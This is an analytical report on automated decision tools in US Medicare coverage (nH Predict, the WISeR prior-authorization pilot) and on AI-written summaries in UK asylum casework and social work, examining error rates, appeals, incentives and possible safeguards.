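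Since January 2024, Medicare rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base coverage decisions on each patient's own circumstances. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, told STAT that insurers can't end payment based solely on a predicted length of stay, and that a clinician must reassess the patient before payment ends. Like European rules on human review, this requirement works only if the clinician is free to disagree with the prediction.

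### Denials before the stay began

The Senate subcommittee's Democratic staff studied an earlier decision, whether the insurer would approve a stay at all. They examined more than 280,000 pages from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. The table gives the share of requests that UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance arm, initially denied.

| Type of request | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
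| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |
| All facilities for care after hospital | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| All medical services | 7.3% | 7.6% |

naviHealth took over these requests in 2021, and 2022 was its first full year, so its procedures are a plausible cause of the increase. The algorithm may not be. STAT found that naviHealth also had written rules that sent some groups, such as people who already lived in nursing homes, straight to a physician. Employees said the physicians usually refused. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict made no decisions about admission, and that a company slide suggesting otherwise was wrong. Its spokesperson said the Senate report "mischaracterizes" its clinical practices, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*.

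The Senate report also mentions targets for staff, but it cites media reports for them, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Another UnitedHealthcare model sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed human review. In a 2021 test, reviews became faster and denials rose. According to the company's minutes, denials rose because the original review had missed evidence against some requests, which staff then found. That would make the extra denials corrections, but review speed and denial rates alone can't show whether they were.

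Another insurer, CVS, considered requiring advance approval less often. It put the plan aside because the effect on savings was "too large to move forward".

### What appeals can show

Patients who appeal a denial often win. A letter published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) cites reports on Medicare Advantage by the health department's inspector general. In one study, 75% of denials of advance approval were overturned on appeal. In a more recent one, the figure was 95% for denials of care after a hospital stay. According to the letter, the 75% figure suggests that the original denials were often unfounded.

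These percentages cover only denials that someone appealed. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 42, and 40 of them win. The reversal rate is 95%. Even if appeals always reach the right answer, the number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 40 to 998, because 958 were never appealed. As with the Dutch parents' objections, the appealed cases are probably stronger than the rest, so the error rate is probably below 95%. But some patients with equally strong cases are too ill to appeal or have nobody to make the phone calls. Having independent clinicians review a random sample of all denials would give a better measure of the error rate.

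A successful appeal can also come too late. Dolores Millam broke her leg in Wisconsin in 2020, and the algorithm predicted a 15-day stay. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying a few days after the predicted date, when she still couldn't put weight on the leg. She lost two appeals but stayed for nearly three months, which cost almost $40,000. A judge ordered full payment a month after she had gone home. A patient who couldn't take on that debt would probably have had to leave.

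A faster appeal goes to an outside contractor, but the insurer can issue another denial within days. A former case manager said she had instructions to request new medical records as soon as a patient won, and that a new denial almost always followed. If a patient has an 80% chance of winning each appeal, the chance of winning four in a row is 41%. naviHealth said repeated denials can have good reasons, such as a newly installed ramp at the patient's home.

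Gloria Bent said her husband Gary, who was recovering from brain surgery, won two of these appeals and lost the third. He came home with a fever, returned to hospital the next day and spent three weeks there with bacterial meningitis. A longer stay might not have prevented the infection, but nurses would have been there when he became ill.

Across Medicare Advantage, fast appeals against the end of rehabilitation coverage rose from about 96,000 in 2020 to more than 227,000 in 2022, partly because enrolment grew. An organisation could use such appeals to find where its predicted recovery times are too short. Lynch said her supervisor instead told her that her patients appealed too often. naviHealth says it asks patients why they appealed so that it can improve its service.

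### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

Late in 2023, patients and the families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) summarises their allegation that the companies used nH Predict to deny care in breach of the patients' insurance agreements. The plaintiffs want to represent a nationwide class of patients.

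According to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025), the judge found that federal Medicare law overrides several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims but let the claims about the insurance contracts continue. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that in September 2025 the court refused to limit the first round of evidence-gathering to whether the tool had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases.

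The court has since ordered UnitedHealth to hand over all documents about nH Predict, along with performance and pay records for care coordinators and medical directors, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The pay records could be the most informative, because they may show whether staff lost money or jobs for letting patients stay longer.

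The case was still at an early stage in the second half of 2026. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence on whether they could sue as a class. In August, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026) asked to change the company's defence. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) describes the dispute as being about the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from reconsidering prices that a regulator has accepted. The doctrine matters here because the plaintiffs say the use of nH Predict meant that members paid too much for their plans. The court had not yet ruled on whether the allegations about the algorithm were true.

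### Advance approval comes to traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare has rarely required doctors to get approval in advance. In January 2026, CMS began requiring it for 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, under a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes the case of Bill Curry, who raises cattle in Oklahoma and drives two and a half hours to a clinic for spinal injections. On a trip in February, he learned that he now needed approval. He came back about a month later, so one injection took ten hours of driving.

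CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) cites an estimate that 25% of US health spending is wasteful, meaning it could be cut without harming anyone's care or health. The agency chose services that it considers prone to fraud or of little value to patients, such as some injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. There is good reason to check these services, since a correct denial can save money and spare the patient the risks of an unnecessary procedure. But the 25% estimate covers all health care, so it doesn't show how many requests for these services are wasteful or how well a reviewer can identify them.

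A different technology company handles the requests in each state. Under CMS instructions, these contractors issue the decisions, and a human clinician has to review every denial. A doctor can skip the request, but then the contractor reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

Accounts differ on who makes the final decisions. In Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, an unnamed engineer says that CMS employees do, and that the AI is much like the text-analysis software insurers have used for decades. The head of Oklahoma's contractor also suggested that CMS had authority over denials. But *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) reports that in May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making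 authority" for some claims to the companies.

### Paying contractors a share of the savings

WISeR contractors receive a percentage of what Medicare saves when it doesn't pay for a requested service. Their share can be as much as 20%, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*. The companies that normally process Medicare claims are paid only the cost of their reviews. A WISeR contractor earns nothing from a denial that a patient overturns on appeal. Low scores for speed and accuracy also reduce its pay, but only by 5–10%, according to records EFF obtained.

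The table compares two hypothetical contractors. Each reviews 1,000 requests for a $2,000 service and keeps 20% of the savings, which is $400 for each denial that stands.

| | Careful contractor | Harsh contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct denials | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong denials | 0 | 200 |
| Wrong denials overturned on appeal | 0 | 20 |
| Pay before any quality penalty | $40,000 | $112,000 |
| Pay after a 10% penalty for the harsh contractor | $40,000 | $100,800 |

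The harsh contractor earns two and a half times as much because few patients appeal and the penalty is small. In practice, it might also lose its contract, and CMS has threatened to withhold payments from one company over missed deadlines. The example shows what the formula rewards, but it doesn't show that any contractor has denied requests to earn more.

### What the released records show

EFF sued CMS under the Freedom of Information Act in March 2026 for documents about WISeR. EFF published about 1,000 pages in September, and *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced over 800 more in October.

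Contractors are supposed to answer requests within 72 hours, but one went unanswered for 83 days. In February CMS told the New Jersey contractor, Genzeon, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. It told Zyter, in Arizona, that the company had sent no decision letters. CMS also required Virtix Health, in Washington, to submit a plan for meeting the deadlines, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).

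Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most causes of its backlog. Zyter blamed a late start and technical problems, which it said hadn't affected its clinical reviews.

Two contractors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. CMS wrote to Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions". Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, had warned CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that the company would approve every request until it was. If it did, a request that Virtix would probably have denied in Washington would have been approved automatically in Ohio, even if the patient's health was the same.

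CMS had released no comprehensive figures on the programme by June, according to the House letter. Innovaccer's *CMS WISeR Model* (2026) reports 45,000 cases since May. The company dismissed about 22% of them as outside the programme and was waiting for medical records on about 15%. It says it approves about 80% of cases, which must mean 80% of the rest, or roughly 23,000 approvals and 6,000 refusals. So the contractor went on to approve treatment for most of the patients who waited for a decision.

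The wait was painful for some patients. In a March survey about Innovaccer, providers wrote that patients were calling their offices in tears. One provider reported watching three patients cry at the bedside while they waited for approval of a procedure to repair a broken vertebra. Providers with complaints are more likely to answer such a survey, and they earn money from the procedures, but these are direct accounts of what patients went through.

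The *WISeR Snapshot Report* from Sen. Cantwell's office includes a hospital association survey of 16 hospitals in Washington. The survey found that procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. The sample is small, and Cantwell opposes the programme. Hanson notes that the letters from CMS don't establish that anyone lost necessary care.

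Most of the documented problems are late decisions, missing letters and websites that didn't work, which could have happened without any AI. EFF says little is known about how the contractors' algorithms work or what data they were trained on. The records therefore provide much more evidence about a rushed launch than about whether the software evaluates requests correctly.

In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering a repeal of WISeR. CMS's *WISeR Model RFA* schedules it to run until the end of 2031, and CMS may add more services. A planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. Waiting three weeks for a back injection prolongs a patient's pain, but the same delay in cancer treatment could let the cancer spread.

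## AI-written summaries in asylum and social work files

In the UK, language models now summarise asylum interviews for the caseworkers who decide claims, and turn social workers' recorded conversations into case notes. Their output is text, unlike the numbers produced by the models behind bail scores, sepsis alerts and predicted recovery times.

Summarization tools produce no scores, so offices have no threshold to raise and researchers have no scores to compare with later outcomes. A child-protection team in Colorado saw a score in addition to the family's records, but a summary can take the place of the records because it is meant to save someone time reading them.

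Errors in a summary are hard to notice because a wrong sentence looks like any other. Suppose an asylum seeker says in an interview that police detained him in March and again in May. If the summary gives a single detention in April, the caseworker might notice that this conflicts with another document. If it correctly describes the detention in March but leaves out the one in May, only someone who has read the transcript or was at the interview can tell that something is missing.

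### The Home Office's pilots in 2024

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses two such tools. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search is a chat tool that finds and summarises official notes on conditions in the countries people have fled. The department tested both in 2024 and published the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

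| | Interview summaries | Country information |
|---|---|---|
| Dates (2024) | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Decision-makers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Decision-makers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses analysed | 26 | 39 |
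| Would keep using the tool | 65% | 54% |

Most users said the interview summaries helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought the summaries contained the right amount of information. About six of the 26 people who answered (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries. For the country information tool, 79% were confident that its answers accurately reflected the official notes.

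Specialists read every interview summary before caseworkers could use it, and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. This protected the people in the pilot, but it also meant the pilot couldn't show what happens when a caseworker relies on a summary with a serious error.

Reviewers checked a sample of decisions from each group and found similar quality with and without the tools. The evaluation doesn't give the sample size or any information about appeals. Appeals would be a useful further test because a tribunal examines the claim independently, although they would mostly reveal wrongful refusals. Appeal results may have been hard to use. The Independent Chief Inspectorate of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026) found that since changing computer systems, the department had been unable to tell its decision-making units the results of appeals against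 their decisions.

The time saving is also ambiguous. Caseworkers with a summary reviewed the transcript 32% faster, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Ministers say that caseworkers still read all the evidence. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, replies that summaries save time only to the extent that they replace the transcript. That is slightly overstated, because people can read a long document faster if they already know the outline. But they may also read it less carefully, and the pilot didn't measure which happened. The caseworkers interviewed said the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but people are often unaware of their own automation bias.

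### What specialists found in 2026

The Home Office gave all asylum decision-makers the country information tool in July 2025 and the summary tool in April 2026. Open Rights Group, which campaigns against the use of AI in immigration decisions, investigated both tools for six months through freedom of information requests and questions from two members of parliament. It published its findings on 12 October 2026 in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*.

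The most recent error figures come from Home Office specialists, who checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026 and failed 45 (22%). The 56 summaries that failed or raised a concern went to a second review, where 30 failed (15% of the original 203).

Open Rights Group points out that both rates are higher than the pilot's 9%, but the two tests may have used different standards. Illingworth reports that a summary fails the newer test if specialists don't find it useful for getting to know the case, or if it scores 2 or lower for factual consistency, so a summary can fail without being false. The specialists also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a bad score on this can't fail the summary by itself. They could still fail such a summary as not useful, but it might pass if it reads well.

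The group also criticises the specialists for checking only about 0.3% of summaries, based on an estimated 70,000 cases over those months. If the 203 they checked were a random sample, that is enough to estimate that the true rate of failure at both reviews was probably between 10% and 20%, however many summaries there were in total. The more serious problem is that nobody checked the rest, which would include about 10,000 summaries unfit for use if the rate were 15%. A sample of 203 is also too small to compare groups, since a nationality that makes up 5% of claims would contribute only about ten summaries.

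Caseworkers can report a bad summary by email, and the inbox received seven reports in four months. If the failure rate is anywhere near 15%, caseworkers rarely notice the errors or rarely report them.

The country information tool has no equivalent checks. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, a minister confirmed in August that testing of the tool had stopped. Both tools use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A current model might make fewer errors, but the department would have to test it on asylum interviews to find out.

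Caseworkers also make many mistakes without AI. In the year to October 2025, before the summary tool fully launched, the department's reviewers rated 54% of sampled decisions satisfactory and 6% probably wrong or in breach of special policies such as safeguarding, according to *An inspection of asylum casework*. Good summaries could help staff who struggle with long transcripts. But 84% of the decision-makers surveyed said senior managers prioritised quantity over quality, and people under that pressure are less likely to check a summary against 50 pages of interview.

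The inspectors also found that some staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in interviews and decision letters without permission. Suspending the approved tools, as Open Rights Group wants, could lead more staff to use unapproved ones.

The promised gains in speed haven't appeared in the overall figures. Electronic Immigration Network reports that the number of monthly decisions since April 2026 has been about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average time from interview to decision has been 29% longer. Staffing and the mix of claims also affect these figures, so they don't show that the tools slowed anyone down.

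### The possible investigation and the Home Office's position

An asylum seeker can correct the record of their interview but can't see the summary of it, and the Home Office doesn't tell them that it used AI. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (March 2026) concluded that the department was probably acting unlawfully. One concern it raised was that people who can't correct false statements about themselves may be denied a right under data protection law.

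On 27 October, PYMNTS's *UK Home Office Scrutinized For AI Use in Asylum Cases* (2026) reported that the Home Office faced a possible investigation. Open Rights Group had asked for an independent audit and an inspection by the borders inspector.

In March a Home Office spokesperson said that "AI will not decide asylum claims" and that the tools would help trained officials make faster, high-quality decisions, as quoted in Newswav's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful*. When a member of parliament asked about accuracy in April, the minister referred back to the 2024 pilots in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. The department has said it plans no independent audit because the tools are still at an early stage.

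The spokesperson's statement doesn't address the main objection, that an official may decide a claim based on wrong or incomplete facts. The early stage of the tools is also a weak reason not to audit them, since caseworkers already use them on real claims.

### Transcription in social work

Social workers use similar technology to write their own records. They record a meeting, and a language model turns the conversation into a transcript, a summary or a draft assessment. According to *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026), 85 UK local authorities were using one such tool in 2025. Parker is an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation that published a study of these tools in February 2026.

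The institute's researchers carried out 39 interviews between spring and autumn 2025 for a study covering 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. Most interviewees were social workers who had used the tools, and the others were senior managers and technical experts, so the study provides little direct evidence of what families think.

CASCAIDr (2026), a social care organisation, summarises the errors interviewees described. The tools had produced false reports of suicidal thoughts, mistranscribed people with strong accents or dialects, and put jokes and remarks about pets into children's files. Some drafts used formal, clinical language that didn't sound like the person or the social worker. Parker adds that names had come out as "gibberish".

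Interviews like these show what kinds of error occur, but not how often. Invented suicidal thoughts might appear in one note in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand. The interviews also leave out any errors that nobody noticed.

LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* describes a test in which AI-generated summaries used words such as "disabled" and "complex" more often for men than for women. They were also more likely to omit women's needs or describe them in milder terms. A social worker who reads one woman's summary may find nothing false in it, and the pattern is almost impossible to notice without comparing many summaries. The test doesn't show how common the problem is in practice, since it is unclear which models councils use.

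Social workers have to approve each draft before it enters the file. Some spend an hour or more checking one, while others skim it in a few minutes and paste it into the case system. Councils disagree about whether the tools are safe enough for safeguarding and legally required assessments. Some forbid them, and others allow them if a worker reviews the output.

The benefits also vary. In the February 2026 CELCIS webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, the institute's researcher Oliver Bruff said that some social workers had halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved two or three minutes at a time. One used the time saved to message children about ordinary things, such as their day at school. Others finished work on time for the first time in years. Several felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to take notes.

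Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland reported savings of up to nine hours a week in a pilot with its adult protection team. A similar saving for its children's social workers might not give them more time with families. The council had found that they worked nine hours a week more than it paid them for, so the saving could just end their unpaid overtime. That would still be worthwhile, since exhausted staff leave. The council planned to repeat its study of how staff spend their time after a year with the tool.

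### From a remark to a court report

This hypothetical example shows how an error could reach someone who never met the person described.

| Date | Document | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Recording of a home visit | A mother says she was so tired last week she could have died |
| 3 March | AI-written draft | "Ms K reported thoughts of ending her life." |
| 3 March | Case file | The same sentence, after the social worker skims the draft and approves it |
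| September | Timeline by a new social worker | "History of suicidal ideation (March)" |
| November | Report to the family court | "In view of the mother's history of suicidal ideation, the children should not return home yet." |

The first social worker heard the remark and could have corrected the draft in ten seconds. By November that worker has left, and the council has deleted the recording. The sentence now appears in two documents, which may look like two pieces of evidence even though one was copied from the other. If the mother denies it, she may seem to be refusing to discuss her mental health.

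A tired social worker could also misremember the remark without AI. Parker says that these tools, used responsibly, may produce records at least as good as an overstretched worker's own notes. But a worker can approve a draft without thinking about each sentence the way they would have to if they wrote the note themselves.

Social workers had caught the false reports of suicidal thoughts that they described to Parker's institute. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says some false warnings of this kind have appeared in official records. Neither source describes a false warning that led to a later decision.

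Better evidence that errors in official records persist and harm people comes from a case that did not involve AI-written text. In October 2024 the Home Office introduced Helios, a new border watch-list system. A dedicated team had corrected errors in the old system in real time, but staff couldn't amend records in Helios. In the first ten days they sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer act on them. ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), from the UK's data protection regulator, says that inaccurate information led to people being wrongly detained for extra checks. The department had also told staff to leave personal information out of their error reports, which made it virtually impossible to identify which records needed correcting.

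Even after someone corrects a summary, uncorrected copies may remain. Prosecutors in Catalonia reportedly cited prisoners' original risk scores after staff had lowered them. A sentence from a summary is harder to find than a score once someone has reworded it.

### Links, sign-off and sampling

Three safeguards could catch errors at different points.

| Safeguard | Catches invented statements | Catches omissions | Main limitation |
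|---|---|---|---|
| Links from each sentence to its source | Yes, if someone follows them | Rarely | Takes time that the tool was meant to save |
| Sign-off by the person described | Often | Often | The person may be unable or afraid to object |
| Checks on a random sample of finished records | Only in the sample | Only if checkers use the original | Leaves most records unchecked |

Links would have helped with Ms K's file, because the first social worker could have clicked on the sentence and heard the original remark. Whoever wrote the court report could have done the same if the council kept the recording. In the Home Office pilot, the designers left such links out of the summaries to keep the tool simple, and some caseworkers said this was why they saved little time. But links wouldn't help anyone find a detention that the summary omits.

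The person described in a summary is most likely to notice an omission. To check the summary, an asylum seeker would need it in a language they can read, and perhaps a lawyer's help. Letting asylum seekers correct the summary of their interview would extend their existing right to correct the interview record. In social work, some people would also object to statements that are true but unwelcome. The file could then include both the statement and the objection, without giving anyone a veto over its contents.

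Sampling can show whether errors are becoming more common and whether they affect some groups more than others. Checkers need to compare the record with the transcript or recording, because a record with an important omission can look complete on its own. They also need to count omissions as failures, which the Home Office's test doesn't clearly do.

Councils could check samples of notes written without AI in the same way. Without that comparison, they can't tell whether the tools put more false statements into people's files than social workers already did.
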